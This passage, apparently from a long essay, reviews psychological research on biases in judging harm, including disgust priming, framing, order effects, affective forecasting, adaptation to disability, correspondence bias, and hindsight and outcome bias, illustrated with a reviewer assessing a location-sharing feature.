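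Levari (2022) used the logic of Parducci's formula to test why the effect occurs. As blue dots became rarer, Levari extended the range of the blue ones, so that an ambiguous dot kept the same relative position. This reduced or eliminated the effect, according to *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025). The table above shows a similar pattern. The act of severity 5 rises from 0.5 in the first row to 0.625 in the second, where severe acts are rarer. It falls back to 0.5 in the last row, where the one remaining severe act is much more extreme. A reviewer who still sees an occasional terrible case may therefore keep a steadier standard than one who sees none. If that case is extreme enough, though, it could also make her too lenient.

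Albrecht and Spektor doubt that the effect is as universal as the first experiments suggested. They note that researchers found it in young men's judgements of muscular bodies but not of thin ones, which may reflect what the media teach men to care about. They also cite evidence that the effect appears mainly when nobody tells people whether their answers are right. When people get feedback, the effect can reverse. This could matter in practice, because a designer who guesses which features will be harmful and never hears what happened is in the same position as Levari's students, but one who regularly sees complaints and injury figures may not be.

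To test whether simple learning could produce the effect, Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network, a program that adjusts itself to fit examples. They used an LSTM, a type of network that keeps a short memory of recent examples. It learned to sort 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1 into high and low, with the boundary at 0.5. High and low numbers were equally common in the first 500 examples, but only 10% of the rest were high.

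On a test set in which high numbers were rare, the network narrowed the rare category, whereas people had widened it to include ambiguous cases. It correctly labelled almost all of the 838 low numbers but only 61% of the 161 high ones. This makes sense for a program that learns by reducing its errors, because when a case is unclear and 90% of recent cases were low, "low" is the safer guess.

Albrecht and Spektor conclude that a simple memory of recent cases is not enough to explain the human effect. But the comparison is not entirely fair, because the network received the correct label for every number during training, whereas Levari's participants never learned whether their answers were right. The network may therefore behave more like people who do get feedback. Albrecht and Spektor got similar results with several settings, but they accept that a more complex network could behave differently.

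### Seeing the same wrong again and again

In the experiments so far, the other cases differed from the one people had to judge, but people also meet the same case repeatedly, particularly on their phones. For *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023) sent 607 Americans five text messages a day for 15 days. Each contained a headline about wrongdoing by a company, and participants replied to rate how interesting it was. Eight of the headlines were invented and came up repeatedly. One of the invented headlines in the study was about a flight attendant who slapped a seven-month-old baby for crying.

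On the sixteenth day, the participants rated how unethical the wrongdoing in 16 invented headlines was, from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("extremely"). Half of the headlines were new. The repeated wrongs got an average rating of 79.40 and the new ones 80.85. The researchers had rotated the headlines among groups of participants, so the difference didn't come from milder stories being repeated. Previous laboratory experiments had found a gap about twice as large. Each extra reading lowered the rating by less than the one before. On the fitted curve, somebody who had seen a headline 16 times would rate the wrong about two points lower than somebody seeing it for the first time.

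The main explanation seems to be that participants were less angry about repeated wrongs. The drop in reported anger statistically accounted for around two thirds of the difference. They also thought the repeated wrongs were a little less unusual, perhaps because they mistook hearing about something often for its happening often. But they rated the repeated headlines as more likely to be true, 51 against 47, though all the headlines were false.

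Reading about an act four times doesn't make the act less wrong, so the difference is a mistake. The difference is very small, and nobody in the experiment came close to thinking it was fine to slap a baby. But someone whose job is to read reports of abuse will see far more than 16 of them. This experiment can't show whether the effect keeps growing over years, or whether it applies to repeated reports of similar wrongs by different people.

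Repetition can also make people condemn a wrong more strongly, if they take it as a sign that the wrong is notorious. Effron and Brady (2025; abstract reprinted in Lewis 2025, *Normalizing*) tested both possibilities in five experiments with 3,939 people. Participants read about corporate wrongs, some of which they saw repeatedly, from three different news outlets or individuals. In three of the experiments, repetition made people condemn the wrongs less. In another, the researchers pointed out that each repeated story had drawn over a million negative reactions. Repetition still dulled people's feelings, but it no longer reduced their condemnation.

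## Experiments that change the wording or the judge's surroundings

In the 2000s, many psychologists came to believe that smells, dirt and passing moods could change people's moral judgements, even when the smell, dirt or mood had nothing to do with the case.

### Disgust from somewhere else

The idea came from Haidt and others, who argued that people condemn an act because they feel a quick flash of revulsion at it. If so, revulsion from another source should make the act seem worse, provided people mistake it for a reaction to the act. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, explain why disgust suits such experiments. People usually get angry because they think somebody has done wrong, so making them angry already involves a moral judgement. But an insect or a decaying corpse can disgust people who don't think anyone has misbehaved.

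In 2005 Thalia Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a particular ordinary word, such as "often". These people rated the acts in short stories as more immoral when the story contained the word. In 2008 Simone Schnall and colleagues released a novelty "fart spray" near some of their participants, who then judged various acts more harshly than people in clean air. In three other experiments, the team sat people at a filthy desk, had them write about something disgusting, or showed them a film scene in which a drug addict searches a revolting toilet. In these, only participants who paid close attention to their own bodies judged more harshly. In a second paper that year, Schnall and two other colleagues reported that people who washed their hands after watching the film scene judged more leniently than people who didn't.

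In 2011, Kendall Eskine and colleagues gave 57 people a bitter herbal drink, a sweet punch or water, and the bitter drink made people judge much more harshly. Psychologists measure such differences with *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. For the bitter drink against water, *d* was 1.09, so the average person given the bitter drink judged more harshly than about 86% of those given water. Hand washing also had a large effect, with a *d* of 0.85.

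### What larger tests found

In 2014 David Johnson, Felix Cheung and Brent Donnellan repeated the hand-washing experiment with enough people to have a 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. They found almost no effect (d = 0.01).

Landy and Goodwin then collected every experiment of this kind they could find, including unpublished ones. Across the 51 experiments, with 5,102 participants, disgust made judgements harsher by an average of 0.11 standard deviations. At that size, the average disgusted person judges more harshly than about 54% of people in the comparison groups, where 50% would mean no effect. An experiment would need about 1,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small, and Eskine's three groups had about 19 people each.

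Even 0.11 may be too high. The published experiments averaged 0.17 and the unpublished ones 0.03, which suggests that successful experiments were more likely to be published. The smaller published studies also tended to report larger effects. When Landy and Goodwin used a standard correction for this pattern, the published average fell to −0.01. The correction is rough because it fills in results for studies that seem to be missing (ten of them here), but the unpublished experiments averaged almost zero without it.

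Most of the researchers had checked that their participants felt disgusted, so weak methods don't explain the small effect. Some of the methods may also have caused other feelings. A person seated at a greasy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter, and a person watching the film may disapprove of the addict. If either feeling carries over to the next judgement, it will look like an effect of disgust. For this reason Landy and Goodwin treat 0.11 as an upper limit.

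Their analysis found larger effects for tastes and smells than for pictures or memories, so the theory might still have held for those senses. Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues (2020) therefore repeated Eskine's experiment in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, which covers 11 studies at universities in the United States and Europe, with 1,137 participants. Each person drank water, fruit punch or bitters and rated from 0 to 100 how wrong six acts were, such as a man cooking and eating his dead dog or a politician who condemns corruption taking bribes. People rated the bitters 5.8 out of 7 for disgust. But the average rating of the acts was 70.7 after bitters, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after punch. When Ghelfi and colleagues combined the studies, they couldn't distinguish the difference between bitters and either other drink from zero, and a true effect larger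 than 0.30 was unlikely.

Schnall and colleagues have argued that disgust influences only people who don't realise where it comes from, since anybody who blames the drink can discount the feeling. In the new data, participants who didn't know what the experiment was about gave an average rating of 72.4 after drinking bitters and 67.9 after drinking water, a statistically significant difference that seems to support this argument. But those who drank fruit punch averaged 72.2, and they hadn't found it disgusting. If the drinks had any effect, it seems to have come from tasting something rather than from disgust.

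Other experiments also make it hard to single out disgust. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016) had people judge offences with one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water. In their first study, those with a hand in ice water judged most severely. In the second, imitation vomit led people to recommend harsher punishment for offences against purity than for other offences. However, Landy and Goodwin found no such difference between kinds of offence across the experiments they collected.

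### Fish and strawberries

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported in *Scents of right and wrong* that smells affect moral judgement, at least at some ages. In their first study, 36 students in Guangzhou came to the laboratory three times, two weeks apart. Each time, they sat near an open bottle that smelled of fish or strawberries, or held plain water, and rated the same six acts from 1 ("not wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"). Three acts hurt a person or an animal, such as stepping on a kitten's tail. The other three were unclean, such as drinking urine.

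The students judged the hurtful acts more harshly with the fishy smell than with the strawberry smell (d = 0.41). But neither smell differed reliably from plain water, and the smells had no reliable effect on judgements of the unclean acts. The link between disgust and purity would predict the opposite pattern.

The second study used picture stories with 93 children aged three to six. Only the 28 children between four and five showed an effect. On average they rated the hurtful acts 3.58 with the fishy smell and 3.32 with plain water, and the unclean acts 3.43 and 3.20. Li and colleagues suggest that children under four don't yet find the smell clearly unpleasant, and that children over five have learned to set it aside. But by that reasoning adults should be even better at this, and the adults showed an effect. Li and colleagues reply that adults may set the smell aside only for the unclean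 acts, which they judge partly by rules about hygiene. They say they arrived at the explanation after seeing the results.

The study adds little to the evidence. There were 24 comparisons between pairs of smells, across both kinds of act and all four age groups. Three were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one. The results were also inconsistent across age groups, since adults' judgements differed between fish and strawberry, and children's between fish and water. Li and colleagues say that their samples were too small and that the finding about children is preliminary.

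Small experiments on disgust have also found significant effects in the opposite direction. *Moral judgment modulation by disgust is bi-directionally moderated by individual sensitivity* reports on two samples, of 23 and 28 people, who saw disgust cues too briefly to notice them. In both samples, the cues made harmful acts in moral dilemmas seem more acceptable, with a combined effect size of d = 0.53. A result from 36 students can't outweigh one from 1,137 people, but nobody has yet run a test of that size with smells or with young children.

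### The same deaths in two wordings

Changing the words has a more dependable effect. In a famous experiment from 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told people that a disease was expected to kill 600 people and asked them to choose between two responses. Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, gives the two versions. Half of the participants had these options:

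- 200 people will be saved.
- There is a one-third chance that all 600 will be saved and a two-thirds chance that nobody will.

The other half had these:

- 400 people will die.
- There is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will.

If 200 of the 600 are saved, 400 die, so the two certain options are the same. The two gambles are also the same, each saving 200 people on average. Yet people tend to choose the certain option when they read about lives saved, and the gamble when they read about deaths. Psychologists call this a *framing effect*.

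This is a good case for the contradiction test, because hardly anyone who saw both versions would say that the right policy depends on the verb in the leaflet. The main doubt is whether participants read the options as the experimenters meant them. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, and a hopeful reader might take it to mean "at least 200". Anyone who read it that way was comparing different options and made no error of logic. That doubt is about why the effect occurs, and the effect itself has held up well. Knobe describes the research on framing as very solid, and his *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* (2021) cites growing evidence that such effects appear in many cultures.

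In the disease problem, people choose a policy rather than rate a harm. But reviewers often get information in one of the same two forms. A company might write that its blocking feature hides 98% of users from people they have blocked, or that it leaves two users in every hundred visible.

### Knobe's argument

Joshua Knobe, an experimental philosopher at Yale, had expected surroundings to matter but has changed his mind. Psychologists once treated both the dirty desk and the disease problem as evidence that trivial influences easily sway people's judgements. He thinks replications have shown that the two effects differ. When researchers repeated a set of philosophical experiments that had changed the text participants read, 90% gave the same result again, but almost none of the experiments that had changed only the surroundings did.

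The comparison is somewhat unfair to the experiments on surroundings. Researchers like to retest the most surprising claims, and many of the experiments with text changed the facts of a case or the question, which ought to affect the answer. The 90% is therefore not a success rate for framing. But the failures extend well beyond experiments on disgust. Joshua Greene and colleagues had people judge moral dilemmas while watching for the number 5 in a stream of digits. The distraction slowed some answers but didn't change the judgements. Another team had people solve tricky puzzles first, to make them more reflective, and reported a borderline statistically significant effect on their moral judgements. A replication with 729 people found no significant effect.

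Knobe (2024), in *Brief Changes to the Situation Don’t Have Much Impact on Judgments*, argues that these failures belong together because each involved a change that lasted only a few minutes. He thinks it would be a mistake to conclude from one that emotion doesn't matter to judgement and from another that reasoning doesn't. He suspects that his own emotions helped to make him a philosopher, but doubts that a stranger who had them for a single day would start philosophising. If emotions shape judgement, they may do so over many years, though he admits that he can't explain why.

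Framing then needs a different explanation, and Knobe finds it in an old idea from philosophy. Judgements are *unstable* if the same question gets different answers from the same person on different occasions. They are *inconsistent* if a person's answers to different questions can't all be right. Inconsistent judgements can be perfectly stable. Knobe says that he himself holds these three views about the disease problem, all at once:

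1. In the version about lives saved, the certain option is right.
2. In the version about deaths, the gamble is right.
3. The right answer can't differ between the two versions.

At least one must be false, but none becomes weaker. He compares this to a visual illusion, which persists after you learn it's an illusion. So someone who knows a lot about framing will probably still feel the pull of each wording.

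### Does the order of the cases refute him?

Order effects are an obvious difficulty for Knobe, because participants read the same words and answer differently depending on what came before. He accepts that such effects are real but argues that they are much rarer than people think.

One well-known finding has failed to replicate. In 2008, Stacey Swain and colleagues asked people whether a man knows the temperature if an implant he is unaware of gives him accurate beliefs about it. People seemed more likely to say yes if they had just read a clear case of somebody not knowing something. Adrian Ziółkowski repeated the experiment three times and found no such effect, and there was none in a later version with 1,626 participants.

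The other example has held up. People who first consider pushing a man off the footbridge are more likely to say it is wrong to turn the trolley towards one person on a side track. Considering the side track first changes people's view of the footbridge much less, and in many studies hardly at all.

Alex Wiegmann and Michael Waldmann think this happens because the man's death on the footbridge is the means of saving the five, so nobody can ignore it. In the side-track case, people can concentrate on the five, unless they have just been thinking about the man and notice the similar victim. If this is right, there should be no order effect in a case where you push three people out of the trolley's way and one person dies as a result, because there too the same push causes the death and the rescue. Wiegmann and Waldmann tested this case and found no order effect.

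Knobe's reply works for these puzzles but not for judgements of harm in general. The order of the cases mattered in most of Kelly and colleagues' scenarios, and Sunstein's participants more than doubled their median award for an injury when they had judged a fraud first. Knobe counts earlier cases as features of a situation, alongside smells and moods, but separating earlier cases from the other two fits the evidence better. An earlier case can change what "severe" means to the reader or draw attention to a victim, whereas a smell provides nothing to reason with.

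### The description or the room

Suppose a reviewer approves a location-sharing feature, and violent men then use it to find their former partners. The experiments suggest that a poor description of the feature is a more likely cause than the reviewer's good mood or pleasant office. The description may have left out who can see the map, or given the risk only as a reassuring percentage. The cases she reviewed earlier that morning may also have influenced her.

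Nobody has counted how often real misjudgements come from each source, so this is inferred from which changes affect people's answers in experiments. Most of those experiments asked how wrong an act was, not how much harm it did. They also tested only brief changes, so they don't show how ten years of working at a women's shelter would affect somebody's judgement.

If Knobe is right about framing, telling the reviewer to be careful won't help much, because each wording will still feel right. It is more useful to give her both wordings, "98% stay hidden" and "two in every hundred remain visible", along with the number of users. With five million users, 100,000 would still be visible to somebody they had blocked.

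## Experiments on predicting harm and explaining it afterwards

People who read a vignette usually learn how the story ends, but a reviewer deciding whether to approve a location-sharing feature must predict how bad the consequences might be for people she will never meet. If something goes wrong, other people will have to explain it and decide whether she should have foreseen it. Psychologists have studied both predicting harm and explaining it afterwards, and have found several ways in which people overlook the circumstances.

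### One event and the rest of life

When people predict how they will feel, which psychologists call *affective forecasting*, they tend to overestimate how much an event will change their happiness and for how long. Assistant professors, for example, predicted that the decision on whether to give them a permanent post would affect their happiness for several years. Among people who had already received a decision, those who got the post were no happier than those who didn't.

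Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000), in *Focalism*, attribute part of this error to people focusing so narrowly on one event that they leave the rest of their lives out of the forecast. A professor who imagines the refusal letter doesn't imagine the dinner party she is giving that week or the car that needs a new battery, though both will take up much of her attention.

An experiment with 88 football fans at two universities in Virginia tested whether thinking about other activities changes how people expect an event to affect them. A month or two before the universities' teams met, the students predicted how happy they would be, from 1 to 9, on the day of the match and on each of the next seven days, if their team won and if it lost. About half of them first filled in a "diary" that seemed to belong to another study. It asked them to pick a day just after the match, estimate how long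 they would spend on ten activities such as classes, meals and seeing friends, and write down what they would be doing in each of its 24 hours. Compared with the other students, they predicted that they would think less about the match and that the result would affect their happiness less over the following three days.

To test whether the diary made forecasts more accurate as well as milder, the researchers repeated the exercise with 27 more fans and asked how happy they were on the day after their team won. Students who hadn't done the diary had expected to be 1.43 points happier than usual, but were 0.14 points less happy than usual. Those who had done it expected to be 0.08 points happier and were 0.54 points less happy. The average error was therefore 1.57 points without the diary and 0.62 with it. With so few people, this difference wasn't statistically significant on the standard test,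 but a test designed for the exact pattern the researchers had predicted did give a significant result. On the Mondays and Tuesdays after matches, other students wrote down what they had been thinking about, and only three of their 283 entries mentioned the match.

This forecast failed, so focalism counts as a source of error under the forecast test. But the experiment measured feelings, not harm, and Feinberg's football fan can be miserable without having been harmed.

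Schkade and Kahneman, in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?* (1998), describe a closely related mistake, the *focusing illusion*. People who focus on one part of something when judging the whole give that part too much weight. The researchers questioned 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in Southern California. Some rated their own satisfaction with life, from −5 to +5. Others estimated the satisfaction of a student at another of the universities who shared their values and interests.

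After the researchers allowed for differences in the students' backgrounds, students in the two regions differed by 0.01 points in how they rated their own lives. Yet Midwesterners predicted that a Californian would be 0.57 points more satisfied than a Midwesterner, and Californians predicted a gap of 0.64. Both groups were right that Californians enjoy their weather more, and the real difference in satisfaction with winter weather was about four points. But they were wrong to think that this would make much difference to someone's satisfaction with life as a whole.

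The researchers ran the study because they wanted to know whether people could predict how climate change would affect the well-being of future generations, and they suspected that people would exaggerate the damage. The Electric Power Research Institute, which electricity companies fund, paid for it. The results don't support much of a conclusion about global warming, because students living through an Ohio winter haven't lost homes or harvests to it. Schkade and Kahneman themselves say that adaptation has limits and that being cold and wet is unpleasant.

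Both errors usually lead people to overestimate harm, but a reviewer who imagines only happy couples using a location-sharing feature will underestimate it. The argument that people get used to things, which a company might use to answer critics, is weakest for harms that keep demanding attention. A fan forgets a lost match because other things happen, but a woman whose former partner turns up wherever she goes has little chance to think about anything else.

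### Forecasts of life with a disability

Disability is a better test than football of whether people can predict harm. In a side study, Schkade and Kahneman asked 119 students how often someone with paraplegia (paralysis of the legs) would be in a good or a bad mood. Students who had never known anyone with paraplegia estimated a bad mood 43% of the time and a good mood 32% of the time. Those who had a friend or relative with the condition estimated 20% and 53%.

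No one with paraplegia answered the questions, so this comparison doesn't show which students were right. But *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* reports that patients generally rate their quality of life higher than people who imagine having the same condition. Healthy people may be concentrating on the disability and forgetting the rest of life, as the football fans did, or they may be forgetting that feelings change with time. In *The impact of considering adaptation in health state valuation*, Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel (2005) describe a version of the second explanation, in which healthy people picture the difficult early period of a condition and don't consider that patients can adapt.

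In *Disability and Sunshine* (2005), Peter Ubel, George Loewenstein and Christopher Jepson tested prompts based on both explanations. One prompt, much like the football diary, drew people's attention to the many parts of life besides the disability, but it didn't make their forecasts more positive. The other asked people to recall an upsetting experience and consider whether their feelings about it had since become stronger or weaker. After doing this, people predicted a better quality of life with a disability.

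The diary may have worked for football because a lost match leaves the rest of the week unchanged. Paraplegia affects getting dressed, travelling to work and visiting friends, so listing those activities may only bring more difficulties to mind. A reviewer predicting a product's effects on people might do better to ask "what will this be like after a year?" than "what else is in their lives?", at least when the product affects most of their day.

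Simulating a disability can make people worse at predicting what it is like to live with one. Many awareness events ask visitors to wear a blindfold or sit in a wheelchair for a few minutes. Silverman, Gwinn and Van Boven (2015), in *Stumbling in Their Shoes*, found that people who had simulated blindness judged blind people less capable of working and living independently than other participants did. A few minutes in a blindfold shows people what blindness is like at first, but teaches them almost nothing about living with it for years.

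### How much of the loss lasts?

A more optimistic forecast is more accurate only if life with a disability is better than people expect. The belief that people adapt almost completely comes largely from a 1978 paper by Philip Brickman and colleagues, which compared lottery winners, people paralysed in accidents, and a control group. The Association for Psychological Science's *Life's Ups and Downs May Stick* points out that the paralysed people were above the middle of the happiness scale but significantly less happy than the controls. Schkade and Kahneman, however, cite the paper as having found only small differences in life satisfaction.

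The same article reports work by the psychologist Richard Lucas, who found that illness and injury do lasting damage to people's satisfaction with life. In 2007 he analysed two national surveys that questioned the same people every year. In one, he followed 679 people for an average of about seven years before they became disabled and seven years after. In the other, he followed 272 people for shorter periods. Their happiness fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, a moderate to large drop, and recovered little. Because he compared people with their own earlier selves, the results can't be due to unhappier people being more likely to become disabled.

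Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, also followed people over time but found more recovery. They estimated that people regain about 30% to 50% of the lost well-being, depending on how severe the disability is, though they call their calculations illustrative. Severity also mattered most in a more recent British thesis by Poole (2022), who found that severe but short-term disabilities lowered life satisfaction by about half a point on a seven-point scale in the year they began.

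These results show that "people adapt" is a bad forecast if it means that the harm disappears. A forecast of constant misery can also be wrong, even if the loss is large and permanent. Neither Lucas nor Oswald and Powdthavee asked healthy people for predictions, so we can't use their results to measure the size of the error.

Adaptation to harm is hard to measure because people may use a scale differently after their lives have changed. A woman who rated her life 8 out of 10 before an accident, and rates it 8 again two years later, may have recovered, or she may have lowered her idea of what a 10 would be. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* calls this change *scale recalibration* and explains that it can also make an improvement look smaller than it was. In one study, patients recovering from surgery reported less improvement in their quality of life than they had expected,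 perhaps because they had changed what they meant by a good quality of life.

The cause of a lasting loss matters too. Hiller's review of the research, *How Does Disability Affect Wellbeing?* (2023), concludes that disabled people have significantly lower well-being on average. That could be compatible with the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes's view that a disability doesn't by itself make life go worse, but that disabled people are more likely to live worse lives because of barriers and stigma. The Blog of the APA's *How Disability Affects Well-Being* (2025) contrasts her view with that of Peter Singer, who thinks disabilities can cut people off from some of life's central pleasures and opportunities. If Barnes is even partly right, nobody can predict how much an accident will harm someone without knowing where she lives, whether she can get on a bus there, and whether employers will hire her.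 A forecaster who would agree that these facts matter but leaves them out also fails the missing-fact test.

Even if a person's happiness fully recovers, they may still have been harmed. Suppose a keen runner loses the use of her legs in an accident, takes up chess and ends up as cheerful as before. On Feinberg's account, the accident still harmed her by setting back an interest, because running was one of her lasting goals.

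### Did researchers ask the right question?

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argue in *Accuracy and Artifact* that the usual test of affective forecasts makes people look worse at forecasting than they are. Researchers typically describe an event and ask people how happy they will feel "in general" once it has happened. Afterwards they ask how happy people are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine and colleagues suspected that people who have just been thinking about an event take the first question to mean "how will you feel about it?" If so, the researchers are comparing answers to two different questions.

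They tested this on 394 students who preferred one of the candidates in the 2008 American presidential election. Three weeks before the vote, John McCain's supporters predicted that they would be unhappy if Barack Obama won, rating their expected happiness at about 3 out of 9 on average. A few days after Obama's victory, those asked how happy they were in general were much happier than they had predicted, while those asked how happy they were about the result were almost exactly as unhappy as they had predicted. Across supporters of both candidates, predicted and actual feelings had a correlation of 0.89 when the question was about the election and only 0.30 when it was general. In a follow-up about a future election, at least three quarters of the people asked to predict their general happiness said they had understood the question to be about the election.

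Levine and colleagues combined 84 studies and found that people overestimated how strongly they would feel by 0.80 standard deviations when researchers asked them, after a delay, how they felt in general. The error was 0.37 when researchers asked after a delay how they felt about the event, and practically zero when researchers asked about the event straight away.

Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, two of the psychologists behind the football experiments, replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013). They said the analysis left out studies that contradicted its claim, misclassified and miscoded others, and combined conditions designed to have opposite effects. With their corrections, the error for questions about the event was 0.53 after a delay, and either 0.50 or 0.35 straight away, depending on whether they included some disputed studies.

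Part of the dispute is about what counts as a delay. Wilson and Gilbert thought it absurd to count a two-minute pause, since people are still thinking about what they have just seen. In response, Levine, Lench and colleagues ran a new experiment, reported in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013). People who had read only a summary of an article about a child's death predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole article, and their predictions averaged 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Those who read the article rated their feelings at 4.33 on average immediately afterwards, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The average was 3.41 for readers who first answered two questions about how well written and how gripping the article was, and 2.93 for readers who first watched a neutral video for two minutes.

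Even a short distraction therefore matters a lot, which supports Levine and colleagues' classification of the studies and fits Wilson's original idea that other events draw attention away from the one people have imagined. The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Levine and colleagues accept that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general happiness, but think that the usual question inflates the error. It is less certain whether people can accurately predict how they will feel about an event, because that part of the analysis rests on few studies, some of which the two sides code differently.

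Suppose a survey asks people how bad it would be to find out that a former partner had been tracking their phone, and the average answer is 9 out of 10. That may be a good prediction of how they would feel when they thought about it. If an analyst estimating harm treats it as a prediction of how the respondents' next year would go, the mistake is the analyst's, not theirs.

### Explaining what people do

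People often have to judge a harm by how those involved behaved. For example, they may have to decide whether a woman who left her location sharing on for months after a separation minded her former partner seeing it. *Correspondence bias* is the tendency to explain what someone did by their character or opinions while underrating the influence of their situation. Edward Jones and Victor Harris showed it in *The Attribution of Attitudes* (1967). They gave students a short essay defending or attacking Fidel Castro's Cuba and told them either that the writer had chosen the side or that someone else had assigned it. The students then estimated the writer's real opinion on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him).

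| Essay | Writer chose the side | Someone assigned the side |
|---|---|---|
| For Castro | 59.6 | 44.1 |
| Against Castro | 17.4 | 22.9 |

The gap between the two essays shrank from 42 points to 21, so the students took some account of the assignment. But if an assigned essay gives no evidence of the writer's opinion, there should be no gap at all. One possible defence of the students is that a convincing essay is some evidence, since it is easier to argue well for something you believe. That defence is weaker in later versions, in which the writers were real students whom the researchers had assigned to a side. In 2018 Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated 28 published findings in many countries, found that people still inferred a strong opinion from an assigned essay. The project was *preregistered*, meaning that the researchers fixed their methods and analysis before collecting data.

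Randomly assigning the essays makes the forecast test possible. The two groups of writers should then hold similar opinions on average, so a reader who expects a large difference between them is wrong.

In *The Correspondence Bias* (1995), Daniel Gilbert and Patrick Malone describe four points at which an observer can fail to account for a person's situation. Their account applies quite directly to the woman with the phone. Suppose her former partner would get an alert if she stopped sharing.

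1. The observer may not know about the situation. He has never heard of the alert, so he thinks she could stop at any time.
2. He may know about it but have the wrong idea of what people do in it. He knows about the alert, but assumes that anybody who was really frightened would switch the feature off anyway.
3. He may misread the behaviour itself. Because he expects a couple who share their locations to trust each other, he takes a brief text message telling her former partner where she is as friendly, when she sent it to keep him calm.
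4. He may start from a conclusion about her and correct it too little. His first thought is that she doesn't mind. He then remembers the alert, but adjusts his opinion only slightly.

An earlier experiment by Gilbert, Brett Pelham and Douglas Krull (1988) shows how easily the last step goes wrong. Participants watched silent clips of a nervous-looking woman talking. Some believed she was discussing embarrassing topics that would make almost anyone nervous, such as her sexual fantasies, while others believed she was discussing pleasant ones, such as travel. Participants with nothing else to do took the topics into account when they judged how anxious she was as a person. Those who also had to memorise the topics took much less account of them, because they were too busy rehearsing the topics to use them in their judgements.

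The missing-fact test works well for an observer who has never heard of the alert, but less well for the participants who were memorising the topics, because they already knew the fact. A reviewer rushing through forty complaints may be in a similar position. Giving her more facts won't help if she has no time to revise her first impression. Participants in these experiments weren't asked how badly anybody was harmed, so the results bear only indirectly on judgements of harm.

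### Assuming that other people are like us

An observer who asks what he would have done in the woman's place may imagine that her situation was much like his own. In 1977 Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House asked students at Stanford University to walk round the campus for half an hour wearing a large advertising board, which in one version read "Eat at Joe's". The students who agreed estimated that 62% of others would agree, while those who refused estimated 33%. Ross and his colleagues called this the *false consensus effect*, meaning that people think their own choice is more common than people who chose differently think it is. Many Labs 2 repeated two of their other scenarios and found the effect in both.

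The two groups of students can't both be right about the share who would agree, so at least one group's average forecast was wrong. But the gap alone doesn't show that anyone reasoned badly. The psychologist Robyn Dawes pointed out that your own choice is evidence about other people, since you are one of them. Suppose you have no idea how many students would wear the board, and consider every share from 0% to 100% equally likely. If you then observe *n* students, of whom *k* agree, your best estimate of the share is:

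(k + 1) / (n + 2)

If you are the only student you have observed, this gives 2/3 (67%) if you agreed and 1/3 (33%) if you refused. The students' estimates were close, at 62% and 33%.

So a stricter test has to give people information about others too. Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement did this in *The Truly False Consensus Effect* (1994), and found that people still gave more weight to their own answer than to a stranger's. That is harder to defend, because your own answer is no better evidence of what most people would do than anyone else's.

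These experiments are about choices and opinions. Assuming that other people's situations are like yours is a further step, and probably a more dangerous one when judging harm. A man who could turn off location sharing tonight without anybody minding may assume that everyone can. His only observation is himself, and people whose partners would punish them for turning it off may be rare among his friends or unlikely to tell him. Dawes's defence doesn't apply if he still believes this after reading reports from women's shelters.

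### Once the outcome is known

Everyone who investigates a harm knows how things turned out, which the people who failed to prevent it didn't. Baruch Fischhoff studied the effect of that knowledge in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). His participants read a short account of fighting between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in the early nineteenth century, and estimated the probability of each of four outcomes. People who didn't know the real outcome gave a British victory a probability of about 34% on average. Others, who read the same account with an added sentence stating that the British had won, gave it about 57%. People who were told that one of the other outcomes had occurred also gave that outcome a higher probability.

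In another experiment, Fischhoff asked people who knew the outcome to answer as if they didn't know it. They still gave the reported outcome a higher probability than people who really didn't know. This *hindsight bias* passes the forecast test in an unusual way, because the participants were in effect predicting the answers of people without their knowledge, and the other group's answers showed that the prediction was wrong. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 890 people in a preregistered study, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), and found a bias of about 0.60 standard deviations.

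People also judge decisions by their results, even when they are told the odds, so hindsight about the odds can't explain it. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and probably give him five more years, but 8% of patients die from it, and his doctor decides to go ahead. Participants thought better of the decision if the operation succeeded than if the man died, although the doctor knew the same things in both cases.

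*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer and colleagues, 2023), a preregistered replication with 692 people, found that outcomes had a larger effect on how people judged decisions (d = 0.77) than in the original experiment (d = 0.21). The effect was almost as strong (d = 0.64) among the many participants who said that people shouldn't consider the outcome when judging a decision. These participants contradicted their own standard, so *outcome bias* passes the contradiction test for them. Someone who thinks that results should count, for example because doctors ought to answer for what happens to their patients, hasn't contradicted themselves.

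Hindsight and outcome bias can distort blame for failing to foresee a harm. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), using a scenario in which a city could pay for precautions against a flood. Of the participants who judged the precautions beforehand, 24% said the city should take them. Of those told that the city had done nothing and a flood had followed, 57% found it negligent, although the legal standard is whether a precaution was reasonable given what people knew at the time. Warning participants about hindsight bias made no significant difference.

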